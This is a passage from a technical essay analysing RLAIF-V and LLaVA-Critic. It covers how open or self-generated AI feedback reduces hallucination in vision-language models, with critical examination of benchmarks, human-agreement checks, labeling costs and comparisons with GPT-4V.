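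VLFeedback had 92.3% human agreement in the RLAIF-V check, while Li and colleagues reported 76% for the same dataset using a different test. Li's volunteers had to say which of two answers was better overall. In the RLAIF-V check, a label counted as correct if the evaluator thought the preferred answer was at least as good as the rejected one, so ties counted as agreement.

Counting ties as agreement, as RLAIF-V does, makes a large difference. Suppose people look at 100 pairs and find the preferred answer better in 70, equally good in 20 and worse in 10. The RLAIF-V rule gives 90% agreement. If people had to pick a winner in every pair and chose at random in the ties, agreement would be about 80%.

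The rule also raises the score that random labels would get. With 20 ties in 100 pairs, tossing a coin for each label would give 60% agreement, since all the ties count as agreement and so would half of the remaining 80 pairs. If a third of the pairs were ties, a coin would reach 66.7%, the same as whole-answer scoring. Nobody reported the share of ties, so the whole-answer labels may have been somewhat better than chance. But the student barely improved, as one would expect if the labels carried almost no information.

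Comparing the four rates with one another is safer, though ties probably don't affect them equally. Two samples from one model are often nearly the same, and people may call such a pair a tie even when the labeler has rejected one more claim in one sample than in the other. VLFeedback pairs answers from different models, including GPT-4V and much weaker open ones, which should leave fewer ties. The rule may therefore make RLAIF-V look slightly better than it is.

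The samples also look small. The rates of 96.7%, 90.0% and 66.7% match 29, 27 and 20 correct labels out of 30, though the 92.3% must come from a sample of another size. If the team checked about 30 pairs per method, RLAIF-V's lead over VLFeedback would be roughly one pair. The low rate for whole-answer scoring would be notable even in samples this small, but the order of the other three methods would not be reliable.

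### GPT-4V's labels or GPT-4V's dataset

In the table, the student trained on feedback from the 34B open model does better than the one trained on feedback from GPT-4V, at 20.6% against 37.9%. Yu and colleagues carefully describe this as a comparison of "feedback data". The experiment doesn't show that the open model is the better labeler, because the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

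VLFeedback has broader aims than RLAIF-V, and faithfulness to the image made up only a third of GPT-4V's rating. RLAIF-V's score counts only false claims, and Object HalBench counts mentions of objects that aren't in the image. A benchmark of chart reading or exam questions might have ranked the two student models differently.

Training on equal amounts of data may also have put VLFeedback at a disadvantage. The full dataset has more than twelve times as many pairs as all four rounds of RLAIF-V, so an equal amount is only a small part of it. In Li's scaling experiment, which used a different student, performance hardly changed until training used more than a fifth of VLFeedback. Using equal amounts is a fair way to compare efficiency, but it may test VLFeedback at a size where it has the least effect.

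The agreement rates support the same conclusion. People agreed with VLFeedback's labels slightly more often than with the 12B labeler's (92.3% against 90.0%), yet the student trained on the 12B labeler's labels hallucinated less (33.0% against 37.9%). The difference in agreement means little with such small samples. Still, more accurate labels can't explain why that student did better, unless the check ranked the two sets of labels wrongly.

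To isolate the labeler's effect, GPT-4V and LLaVA-NeXT would both have to judge the same answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B, once as wholes and once claim by claim. A separate student would then be trained on each of the four sets of labels. Yu's team produced the two sets from open models. GPT-4V never judged the student's answers claim by claim, and VLFeedback doesn't provide GPT-4V's whole-answer verdicts on them either, since its pairs mix answers from 12 models. HSA-DPO, a method from the same period, used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to look for hallucinations in 6,000 image descriptions. According to Yu and colleagues, it used the results to train a separate 40B detector, so it doesn't provide the missing comparison.

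GPT-4V would probably have done the same job at least as well as LLaVA-NeXT, though any estimate of the difference would be unreliable. It was slightly more accurate on AMBER's questions with fixed answers, which resemble the questions about claims, and nothing in the results suggests that it would have done worse.

### Why the student's own answers matter

One of those differences, the source of the answers, has an experiment of its own. Yu and colleagues took the questions from the RLHF-V dataset and trained LLaVA 1.5 7B in three ways:

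- on the human corrections as they stood;
- on pairs of the student's own answers, which LLaVA-NeXT had labeled claim by claim;
- on the same pairs, but with the human-corrected answer in place of each preferred one.

Training on the student's own pairs gave a response-level hallucination rate of 10.1%. Using human-corrected answers as the preferred ones raised the rate to 25.7%, even though these answers were better and the labels became more accurate. Training on the human corrections alone also gave a rate much higher than 10.1%.

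The likely reason is that the student can tell the preferred answer from the rejected one by its style, without looking at the image. This also explains the weak "GPT-4V as Best" control in the VLFeedback experiments. In the mixed pairs, LLaVA 1.5 7B wrote all of the rejected answers and none of the preferred ones. Yu and colleagues report that Muffin wrote 38.7% of the original answers in the RLHF-V dataset, LLaVA 1.0 wrote 28.8%, and three other models wrote the rest.

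Yu's team also suggests that the human corrections fix different mistakes from the ones LLaVA 1.5 makes. They compared models' scores in the eight question categories of MMHal-Bench and found almost no correlation between LLaVA 1.5 and either Muffin or LLaVA 1.0 (−0.09 and −0.08). The correlation between LLaVA 1.5 and OmniLMM, another open model, was 0.81. This evidence is weak because each correlation is based on only eight pairs of scores. The corrections also helped LLaVA 1.5 somewhat, since adding them to RLAIF-V's pairs lowered its hallucination rate further.

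It's less clear whether the answers have to come from the student model. Pairs made from OmniLMM's answers also reduced hallucination in LLaVA 1.5, so it may be enough for both answers in a pair to come from the same model.

Changing the source of the preferred answers made the result 15.6 points worse, which is close to the 17.3-point gap between the RLAIF-V and VLFeedback students. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't be valid, because they come from different experiments and VLFeedback mixes its sources less rigidly. But the source of the answers could explain most of the gap even if the labelers were equally good.

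### Counting errors or taking their share

A second ablation concerns the rule that combines the verdicts, which could use the share of claims the labeler rejected instead of the number. The two rules often agree, but not when answers differ in length. Suppose the labeler rejects two of ten claims in a long answer and one of two in a short one. The short answer wins by number, with one rejected claim against two, but the long answer wins by share, with 20% against 50%.

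| Rule | Human agreement (%) | Object HalBench, response level (%) | Object HalBench, mention level (%) | MHumanEval (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| count of rejected claims | 96.7 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 41.8 | 79.9 | 85.9 |
| share of rejected claims | 83.3 | 27.1 | 13.9 | 53.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 |

Counting beat the share rule on every measure that Yu and colleagues report, by a large margin on Object HalBench. Under the share rule, an answer can make up for describing a man who isn't in the image by adding safe remarks about the wall, the street and the sky. People evidently didn't think such padding made an answer more trustworthy.

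Some of the counting rule's advantage may come from the test. The response-level rate ignores how many objects a description gets right, so it rewards the same caution as the counting rule. But the counting rule nearly halved the mention-level rate too, and that measure is closer to the share rule, so it is hard to attribute the whole result to the choice of measure.

This table also shows roughly how much scores vary between training runs. The counting student had a lower MHumanEval rate than the finished RLAIF-V 7B (41.8% against 44.5%) and a higher AMBER accuracy (79.9% against 76.8%), but a higher rate on Object HalBench. Across the three experiments, students trained with the full method had Object HalBench rates of 10.1%, 13.3% and 20.6%, so gaps of a few points between students from different experiments mean very little.

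### What the labels cost

Collecting the data for RLAIF-V 7B took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours for 16,000 questions. That is about 86 seconds of GPU time per question, mostly because each question has several answers, each answer contains several claims, and each claim needs a separate query to a 34B model. Yu and colleagues call labels from proprietary models costly, but their figures don't show that open labels are cheaper.

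If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the whole collection costs about $770, or 4.8 cents per question. The cost per question would be 2.4 cents at $1 an hour and 9.6 cents at $4. Since the team kept at most two pairs per question, a pair costs at least 2.4 cents at $2 an hour.

A few cents per question is a more plausible cost for VLFeedback than the 0.4 cents that Li and colleagues give. At that price, the open labels cost about as much per question as GPT-4V's, and more per pair, because each VLFeedback question yielded nearly five pairs. The comparison is also rough because Yu's 48 hours include sampling the student's answers, while Li's figure covers only the labeling.

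The better reasons to use an open labeler concern control. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4V, but nobody can withdraw weights that a team has already downloaded. LLaVA-NeXT also gives direct access to its probabilities, which RLAIF-V needs. A laboratory with idle GPUs would pay less than the rental price, but for a team without any, GPT-4V was probably the cheaper labeler in 2024.

### The student and its labeler

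RLAIF-V 7B hallucinated less than the model that labeled its training data, and this is what Yu and colleagues mean when they say it outperforms its labeler. Its results on the other measures are less favorable. The table also includes GPT-4V for comparison.

| Test | RLAIF-V 7B (student) | LLaVA-NeXT 34B (labeler) | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level hallucination (%, lower is better) | 10.5 | 12.6 | 13.6 |
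| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination (%, lower is better) | 44.5 | 53.4 | 45.9 |
| RefoMB, trustworthiness win rate against GPT-4V (%) | 47.2 | 44.4 | 50.0 |
| RefoMB, overall win rate against GPT-4V (%) | 22.5 | 35.4 | 50.0 |
| AMBER, accuracy (%) | 76.8 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| MMStar | 35.4 | 51.6 | 50.4 |

The 2.1-point lead on Object HalBench is about six descriptions if each of the 300 images gets one, so it could easily be chance. The human-graded MHumanEval is better evidence. The student had a hallucination in 65 of 146 answers and the labeler in 78, a difference that is suggestive but not conclusive in a test of this size. The student's lead over GPT-4V on the same test is two answers.

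The RefoMB figures come from GPT-4, which compares each answer with GPT-4V's using a long, human-checked description of the image. People agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts. Trustworthiness depends on the number of hallucinations, and the overall verdict also depends on helpfulness. The student's lead in trustworthiness amounts to about three of the 99 questions, which is within the noise. Without RLAIF-V training, LLaVA 1.5 scored 30.8% in the first version of the paper and 36.9% in the current one.

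In Yu and colleagues' category results, the student had a higher trustworthiness win rate than the labeler in fine-grained perception, which covers objects and their attributes (68.2% against 50.0%), but a lower one in reading text (26.1% against 36.4%). The labeler had the higher overall win rate in seven of the eight categories and tied in the other, where neither model won any comparisons. In creative tasks, such as writing a story about an image, the student was slightly more trustworthy than the labeler but won only 30.2% of the overall comparisons, compared with the labeler's 50.0%.

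AMBER and MMStar are much larger tests, so their results aren't open to the same doubt about chance. The student's accuracy on AMBER rose from 73.5% to 76.8%, closing about two fifths of the gap with its labeler. On MMStar it improved slightly over its base model but stayed 16 points below the labeler. Evidently, a student trained with DPO on claims about pictures doesn't gain the labeler's ability to read diagrams or solve science problems.

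The pattern makes sense given the labeler's task, which was to answer yes-or-no questions about claims. On AMBER, the test most like that task, the labeler was still clearly better than the trained student. The student learned to leave out claims that the labeler would reject. LLaVA-NeXT, the labeler, never had this training, so its own descriptions could contain errors that it would have caught if asked about them one at a time. Checking a statement is easier than writing a long description without a mistake, and RLAIF-V uses the labeler's skill at checking to make the student better at writing descriptions. A fairer comparison would first put LLaVA-NeXT through the same four rounds of training.

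Yu's team objects to learning from a much stronger model, but their own labeler, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, was also strong. It scored slightly higher than GPT-4V on MMStar and only two points lower on AMBER. It led its student on MMStar by about as much as GPT-4V led Silkie. The 7B experiment therefore shows that a strong open model can provide useful labels in place of a proprietary one, but it can't show that a student learns as well from a labeler no stronger than itself.

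## RLAIF-V 12B: a model that labels its own answers

Yu and colleagues tested whether a VLM can improve without a stronger one by repeating the RLAIF-V procedure with a single open model, OmniLMM 12B, as both student and labeler. OmniLMM writes several answers to each question, then answers a yes-or-no question about each claim in them. Collecting the data for all four rounds took 50 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took another eight hours.

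The student starts as OmniLMM and gets new weights after each of the four rounds, but the original OmniLMM labels the answers in every round. If training also made the student a better judge, the labels wouldn't improve. The team chose a version of OmniLMM that had not been through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

OmniLMM still relies on the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B from the 7B experiment to split the answers into claims and turn them into questions. Llama doesn't receive the image, so it can't provide information about its contents, but it does part of the work that OmniLMM would otherwise have to do as a judge. The experiment shows that a VLM can improve without a stronger VLM, but not that it can improve entirely on its own.

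### The comparison with GPT-4V

The paper's title claims "super GPT-4V trustworthiness". The paper's 2024 version and 2025 conference version give different results for RLAIF-V 12B, and the table includes both. The figures for the untrained OmniLMM come from the 2024 version.

| Test | OmniLMM, untrained | RLAIF-V 12B (2024) | RLAIF-V 12B (2025) | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level hallucination (%, lower is better) | 12.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
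| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination (%, lower is better) | 50.7 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 45.9 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%, lower is better) | 36.5 | 29.2 | 32.3 | 28.1 |
| AMBER, accuracy (%) | 86.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 83.4 |
| RefoMB, trustworthiness win rate against GPT-4V (%) | 48.0 | 62.1 | 58.1 | 50.0 |
| RefoMB, overall win rate against GPT-4V (%) | 23.7 | 32.8 | 28.3 | 50.0 |
| MMStar | 39.7 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 50.4 |

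The lead is clearest on Object HalBench. A rate of 4.5% is low even by recent standards. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) reports a best result of 4.13%, using the much newer Qwen3-VL. But with rates this close to zero, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between good models. OmniLMM was also roughly level with GPT-4V on this test before any RLAIF-V training.

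The human-graded MHumanEval matters more. RLAIF-V 12B hallucinated in 52 of 146 answers and GPT-4V in 67. This is decent evidence that RLAIF-V 12B hallucinates less, though a gap of 15 answers isn't conclusive in a test of this size. The abstract of the paper's 2024 version described the model as beating GPT-4V "by a large margin". That version reported hallucinations in 43 of RLAIF-V 12B's answers, so the gap has since shrunk by more than a third.

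On MMHal-Bench, RLAIF-V 12B did worse than GPT-4V by about four answers out of 96, a difference too small to rank the two models. On AMBER it beat GPT-4V by 4.6 points, but OmniLMM already led by 3.1 points before training, so self-labeling can account for only a third of the lead.

The results support the claim that RLAIF-V 12B's answers contained hallucinations less often than those of GPT-4V, a model from 2023, and the evidence is strongest for descriptions of photographs. They don't suggest that RLAIF-V 12B understood images better in general or was the better assistant, since GPT-4V was far ahead on MMStar and in the overall comparisons on RefoMB.

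The comparison with OmniLMM is more favorable to RLAIF-V 12B. In the 2024 version, the 12B model did better than OmniLMM, its labeler, in all seven rows, whereas RLAIF-V 7B did not beat its 34B labeler in every row. Most of the 12B model's gains are on hallucination measures, and its 1.2-point rise on MMStar could be chance.

### How RefoMB compares two answers

Yu and colleagues built RefoMB because existing hallucination tests covered only common objects, restricted the answer format, or needed human graders. It has 120 images from seven older benchmarks, with three questions about each image. The questions cover eight skills, including recognizing details, reading text, writing stories, and predicting what happens next.

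GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4V's, using a written description of the image, so GPT-4V's own win rate is 50% by definition.

The team used the text-only GPT-4 as the judge because they found that GPT-4V, which can process images, often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. It therefore couldn't reliably count another model's hallucinations. Using GPT-4 also avoids having GPT-4V grade its own answers, although both models come from OpenAI.

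This makes the verdicts depend mostly on the descriptions, which average 706 words. GPT-4V drafted them from six different prompts, and GPT-4 merged the drafts. Annotators then corrected errors and added details over at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students checked each result. The descriptions are much fuller than the object lists in MMHal-Bench, which probably explains why people agreed with more of RefoMB's verdicts. In samples of 100 comparisons, RefoMB also had fewer ties than MMHal-Bench (9 versus 34).

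The design could still favor either side. The instructions tell GPT-4 that the description covers everything in the picture, so a true detail that the description omits can count as a hallucination. GPT-4V wrote the first drafts of the descriptions, so they are more likely to include the details it tends to mention. On the other hand, the instructions promise GPT-4 an imaginary $100,000 for each additional hallucination it finds. That could make it harsher on long, detailed answers, which GPT-4V tends to give, because they contain more statements to object to.

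In one published comparison, GPT-4V and RLAIF-V 12B answered a question about the positions of the people in a photo of a woman at a desk. GPT-4V answered that she was facing the viewer with her hands over a calculator, and it mentioned an open book and some binders. RLAIF-V 12B answered that she was at a desk, using a calculator and a book, but left out which way she was facing. According to the description of the photo, she was looking down at the book, so GPT-4 counted one hallucination against GPT-4V and preferred RLAIF-V 12B's answer.

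The main results use 99 of the 360 questions, on which the student's trustworthiness win rate was 58.1%. On the other 261, the student's trustworthiness win rate was 54.8% and its overall win rate was 25.9%. Across all 360 questions, the trustworthiness win rate was 55.7%, just far enough above 50% that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### How a model can learn from its own verdicts

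It seems odd that OmniLMM could correct its own errors. If it generates the claim that there is a man beside the bicycle, why would it reject that claim a moment later?

One explanation, as with RLAIF-V 7B, is that checking a claim is easier than writing a full answer. A direct question about the man removes the surrounding text that made him seem likely. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA 1.5 described a wall clock that wasn't in the image. When asked whether the image contained a clock, the same model correctly said no.

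The team had LLaVA 1.5 7B describe 500 COCO images, then asked it whether each object it had wrongly mentioned was in the image. Whenever the model said no, they deleted the object from the description. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of false object mentions fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. By the second measure, the model rejected roughly two fifths of its false mentions and confirmed the rest.

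In this test, Chen and colleagues asked only about objects that weren't there, so a model that always said no would have got a perfect result. Measuring how well LLaVA 1.5 checks its own claims would also require questions about the objects it had described correctly.

Catching two fifths of the errors sounds too poor for a labeler, but RLAIF-V doesn't need a verdict on every answer. Suppose two answers differ in one claim, which is false in one answer and true in the other. The labeler rejects false claims 40% of the time and true claims 5% of the time (the second figure is invented), and its mistakes are independent. There are three possible results:

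- It rejects only the false claim, with a probability of 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, and the label is correct.
- It rejects only the true claim, with a probability of 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the label is wrong.
- It rejects both or neither, with a probability of 0.59. The scores are equal, so RLAIF-V makes no pair.

About 93% of the resulting labels are correct (0.38 out of 0.41), even though the labeler missed most of the false claims. Its misses mostly reduce the number of labels rather than their accuracy. However, the student learns only about errors that the labeler can sometimes catch. If OmniLMM judges a particular false claim to be true every time, no number of pairs will train the student to stop making it.

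Sampling several answers matters for the same reason. If 40% of OmniLMM's answers mention the man, two random answers differ on this point 48% of the time, and each such pair can teach the student to leave him out. If every answer mentions him, no pair can teach this. Self-labeling can make a model more consistent at something it already does some of the time, but it has no obvious way to teach the model to recognize something new.

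Another of the team's experiments supports part of this account. In the 2024 version of the paper, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on labels from three models, including LLaVA 1.5 7B itself. Each model judged answers claim by claim and, separately, gave each answer one overall score.

| Labeler | Object HalBench, claim by claim (%, lower is better) | Object HalBench, whole answer (%, lower is better) | AMBER accuracy, claim by claim (%) | AMBER accuracy, whole answer (%) |
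|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B (the student itself) | 39.5 | 48.4 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 33.0 | 46.7 | 75.2 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 20.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 74.5 |

Before training, LLaVA 1.5 7B had a response-level hallucination rate of 53.6% on Object HalBench and an accuracy of 73.5% on AMBER. Both improved after it was trained on its own labels, so self-labeling can also help a much weaker model than OmniLMM.

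A stronger labeler is still worth having when one is available. The 34B labeler reduced the hallucination rate by 33 points, compared with 14 for the student's own labels. A model's own labels can also make it worse. When LLaVA 1.5 gave its own answers overall scores, its accuracy on AMBER fell by 19 points.

These experiments establish that a model's own claim-by-claim labels can reduce its hallucinations. A plausible conjecture is that OmniLMM improved because it checks claims better than it writes them. However, Chen and colleagues measured this difference on LLaVA 1.5, not on OmniLMM, and neither team showed that a student improves most on the kinds of claims it checks best, which would be much stronger evidence.

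### Whether the student merely says less

The labels may also have taught the student to mention fewer things, since RLAIF-V's scoring rule doesn't penalize omissions. Balancing answer lengths doesn't prevent this, because an answer can be long and still name fewer objects.

The best evidence comes from RLAIF-V 7B, the student with the 34B labeler. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared its descriptions of 500 COCO images with those of the untrained LLaVA 1.5 7B. The trained model's descriptions were slightly longer, averaging 93 words instead of 90, but they named 2.2 different kinds of object instead of 3.2, and recall fell from 80.5% to 68.4%.

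To see how much of the improvement came from saying less, Lee made the untrained model stop earlier by adding a constant to the score of the token that ends an answer. Lee raised the constant until the model's recall matched that of RLAIF-V 7B. The share of object mentions that were false was 14.4% for the untrained model at full length, about 7.7% when it stopped early, and 3.4% for RLAIF-V 7B.

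Stopping early reproduced 61% of the gain without any training, and 58% on a second set of 500 images. Lower recall can't explain the remaining four to five points, so the student learned something beyond saying less. Lee also found that, of four trained versions of LLaVA 1.5, only RLAIF-V had a large preference for real objects that depended on the image.

When Lee made the student, RLAIF-V 7B, continue past its usual stopping point, it recovered just 2% of the lost object recall, and 94% of the added object mentions repeated kinds of object it had already named. The untrained model's description of the same image named about half of the objects the student had missed. Training seems to have removed these objects from the student's descriptions, rather than only making the descriptions end earlier.

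The loss depends on the images. On AMBER's description task, coverage of the objects present fell only from 51.8% to 50.0%, and early stopping explained a fifth of the gain. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller loss on that task, from 50.0% to 49.8%. In the same paper's Object HalBench results, though, an F1 score combining correctness with coverage fell from 72.4 to 69.8 while the response-level hallucination rate dropped from 51.4% to 9.4%. The paper also reports a combined loss of 6.7 points over four tests of general ability.

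Liu and colleagues argue that omission is a form of hallucination, because leaving an object out of a description amounts to assuming that it isn't there. That stretches the term "hallucination", since a caption can't mention everything, but omission matters for comparisons with GPT-4V. According to the figures they cite, GPT-4V mentioned 67.1% of the objects in AMBER's images. RLAIF-V 7B made fewer false mentions (3.1% against 4.6%) but named about a quarter fewer of the objects present.

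A tendency to answer "no" can also affect scores on yes-or-no tests. On POPE, Lee found that RLAIF-V 7B was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the untrained model. Shifting the untrained model's threshold so that it answered "yes" as often as RLAIF-V 7B brought its accuracy to within 0.8 points of RLAIF-V 7B's. The same shift toward "no" could explain the 12B model's small gain on AMBER if most of the correct answers there are "no".

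Lee and Liu's team both tested the 7B student, so their results don't settle the question for RLAIF-V 12B, which had a different starting model and labeler. The scoring rule was the same, so some loss of coverage is likely. Still, the 12B model can't have improved only by becoming less informative. Its overall win rate on RefoMB's 261 further questions, which takes helpfulness into account, rose from 16.5% to 25.9% with training. Its score on LLaVA Bench, a set of open questions whose answers GPT-4 grades, also rose slightly in the 2024 version, from 72.7 to 74.3, compared with 93.1 for GPT-4V.

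In another published example, a screenshot contained a short program that prints "Hello World". RLAIF-V 12B and GPT-4V both gave the right output with long explanations. RLAIF-V 12B's explanation was no less thorough and was more accurate, because GPT-4V wrongly said that a semicolon was missing.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A model trained with DPO can also rate its own answers after training. The conference version of RLAIF-V uses this for best-of-N selection: the model draws N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest reward. The reward is the average change that training made to the log-probability of each token:

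$$r(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\rho(y).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The other symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss. This stage uses no labeler. An answer gets a high reward if training made its wording more probable, which should be true of answers that resemble the preferred ones.

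Without the division by $|y|$, length would distort the choice. Suppose an answer of 10 tokens has a total log-ratio of −1 and one of 40 tokens has a total of −2. The short answer has the higher total, but the long one has the higher average (−0.05 per token versus −0.10). When totals are positive, the unnormalized reward can favor long answers instead. Averaging removes the direct effect of length but, like scoring by the share of rejected claims, may favor answers padded with safe remarks.

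The RefoMB results show what best-of-N added. All figures are win rates against GPT-4V in percent.

| Model | Trustworthiness, 99 questions | Trustworthiness, 261 questions | Overall, 99 questions | Overall, 261 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 36.9 | 36.8 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 47.2 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 18.2 |
| RLAIF-V 7B, best-of-N | 55.7 | 48.7 | 24.4 | 18.8 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 44.7 | 45.4 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
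| RLAIF-V 12B | 58.1 | 54.8 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
| RLAIF-V 12B, best-of-N | 62.9 | 56.9 | 30.3 | 25.2 |

On the smaller set, best-of-N lifts even the 7B model above GPT-4V in trustworthiness. On the larger set, the 7B model stays just below GPT-4V, the 12B model gains only 2.1 points, or five to six questions, and overall win rates hardly change. Selecting by the reward seems to yield answers with somewhat fewer hallucinations, as expected from the labels behind it, but not more helpful ones.

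Best-of-N also takes N times as much compute to generate an answer, and GPT-4V's answers were not selected this way, so the results without best-of-N are the fairer comparison.

### Reusing the labels for other models

Pairs that OmniLMM generated and labeled can also train other models. Yu and colleagues used data from the first of the 12B model's four rounds to run DPO on LLaVA 1.5 7B, LLaVA 1.5 13B and two versions of MiniCPM-V, a family of small open VLMs. Hallucination on Object HalBench and errors on AMBER both decreased, in some cases by more than they did for OmniLMM.

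LLaVA 1.5 7B's larger gains are not very surprising, because it began with more than four times OmniLMM's response-level hallucination rate and so had many more errors to correct. It was also learning from a stronger model rather than from its own labels, since OmniLMM did better on every test in the table of GPT-4V comparisons. Still, the result shows that useful pairs needn't come from the model being trained, and that a developer can produce the labels once and use them for several models.

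The MiniCPM-V releases later used RLAIF-V. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) describes drawing ten answers per question from the model being trained and having a separate model label them. The labeler was OmniLMM 12B for MiniCPM-V 2.0 and LLaVA-NeXT 34B for the later MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Using a separate labeler was sensible, since LLaVA 1.5 7B did much better with the 34B labeler than with its own labels.

### Self-labeling since RLAIF-V

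Later methods try to get more reliable signals from the student. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) criticizes approaches that rely on a model's implicit assessment of itself and instead uses contradictions in the model's behavior. If a model generates a description that includes a clock and then a statement that there is no clock, one of the two is probably wrong.

Chen and colleagues based a method called OSCAR on the gap they had measured. The student writes an answer sentence by sentence and explores several continuations at each step. It also judges whether each sentence mentions an object that isn't in the image, and the probability it gives to "no" becomes part of the sentence's reward. The best and worst continuations form preference pairs for DPO, and the updated student then produces new pairs.

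OSCAR reports lower hallucination and better general ability, but it isn't purely self-labeling. A finished answer earns a further reward only if every object it names appears in COCO's human-made labels. The results therefore can't show how much the student would have improved using only its own judgement.

Their work does give a reason to be wary of the obvious alternative, copying a stronger model. They fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 7B on up to 10,000 descriptions by Qwen3-VL 8B, a far better model. LLaVA's F1 score on POPE fell below the original 85.9, and it fell further as they added data. Chen and colleagues say the student learned to guess, which is much like the explanation Sun's team gave for the harm of imitation. The result doesn't count against preference labels from a stronger model, because that model can still rank answers the student wrote itself.

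CSR, a self-rewarding method that also uses the image-text matching model CLIP to adjust its scores, did poorly in Lee's tests despite a large drop in hallucination rate. It reduced false object mentions in LLaVA 1.5 7B from 14.4% to 5.5%, but cutting short the answers of the model without CSR training reproduced 86% of the gain on the first set of COCO images, 74% on the second, and all of it on AMBER.

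## LLaVA-Critic: an open judge trained on GPT-4o's judgements

A team can also pay for a proprietary judge's verdicts once, train an open model to imitate them, and use the open model for all further labeling. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLaVA-Critic* with GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V. They built 7B and 72B versions of their judge from LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM from the same year. LLaVA-Critic judges whole answers, the kind of labeling that had failed in the RLAIF-V experiments.

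### What came from GPT-4o

The training set has about 113,000 examples based on 46,000 images. Each example contains an image, a question, one or two answers and the criteria for judging them. The model learns to produce a verdict and a written reason for it.

| Examples | Number | Who decided the verdict | Who wrote the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores for single answers | 72,782 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
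| pairs from VLFeedback | 20,000 | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
| ties from VLFeedback | 5,000 | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
| pairs from LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | people | GPT-4o |
| pairs from RLHF-V | 5,700 | people | GPT-4o |

GPT-4o therefore supplied 64% of the verdicts, GPT-4V 22% and people 13%. GPT-4o also wrote all the reasons, and reference answers for some of the scoring tasks.

For the pairs, GPT-4o had to explain an existing verdict from another source. If that verdict was wrong, LLaVA-Critic learned from a fluent argument for it. Apart from ties, Xiong's team used only VLFeedback pairs whose average ratings differed by more than 0.6. This filter removes close calls but not errors with a large rating gap. When GPT-4V wrongly denied that there was a clock on the wall, its ratings differed by at least 1.3, so that pair would have passed the filter.

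### Agreement with GPT-4o and with people

The 7B judge's scores for single answers had an average correlation of 0.73 with GPT-4o's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Untrained LLaVA-OneVision 7B reached only 0.36 and often gave the same verdict regardless of the answer, such as a tie on one benchmark or a 6 out of 6 on MMHal-Bench. The 72B model started higher, and training raised its correlation from 0.63 to 0.75.

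These figures measure how well LLaVA-Critic imitates GPT-4o, including GPT-4o's mistakes, so human labels are a better test. On 2,000 pairs from WildVision Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the 72B judge agreed with people's preferences 73.6% of the time, leaving out ties. GPT-4o agreed 73.4% of the time and the 72B model without critic training 70.8%. Critic training helped the 7B model more, raising its agreement from 64.0% to 72.2%.

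On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with prompts that the judge had not been trained on, LLaVA-Critic 72B was slightly behind GPT-4o, with 71.5% agreement against 73.6%. It was also slightly behind on single-answer scores, which had a correlation of 0.39 with human scores, against 0.44 for GPT-4o. Xiong and colleagues hope that open judges will lead to "superhuman" feedback, but in these tests LLaVA-Critic came close to GPT-4o without clearly exceeding it.

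### The students trained on its labels

To test the judge as a labeler, the team used LLaVA-OneVision as the student and took questions from LLaVA-RLHF. The student wrote five answers to each question, and the judge compared every pair in both orders, making 20 comparisons. If $a_{ij}$ is the score of answer $y_j$ relative to answer $y_i$, the total for answer $y_i$ is

$$r_i=\sum_{k\neq i}a_{ki}-\sum_{l\neq i}a_{il}.$$

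Using both orders protects against position bias. If the judge gives whichever answer comes second a fixed bonus, that bonus appears four times in every answer's total, so it cancels when the totals are compared. The answers with the highest and lowest totals form one preference pair. The student trains on these pairs with DPO and then generates new answers, and this cycle runs for three rounds.

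The team compared LLaVA-Critic with two other labelers: the LLaVA-RLHF reward model, which was trained on human preferences, and LLaVA-OneVision without critic training. The table shows the students' scores, and higher is better on every benchmark. LLaVA-in-the-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder, WildVision-Bench and LiveBench test visual conversation. LLaVA-in-the-Wild scores are relative to a reference answer, so they can exceed 100.

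| Student and labeler | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LLaVA-Wilder | WildVision-Bench | LiveBench | Video captions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before DPO | 90.7 | 67.8 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.75 | 3.19 |
| 7B, untrained LLaVA-OneVision | 98.6 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.77 | 3.79 |
| 7B, LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 97.5 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
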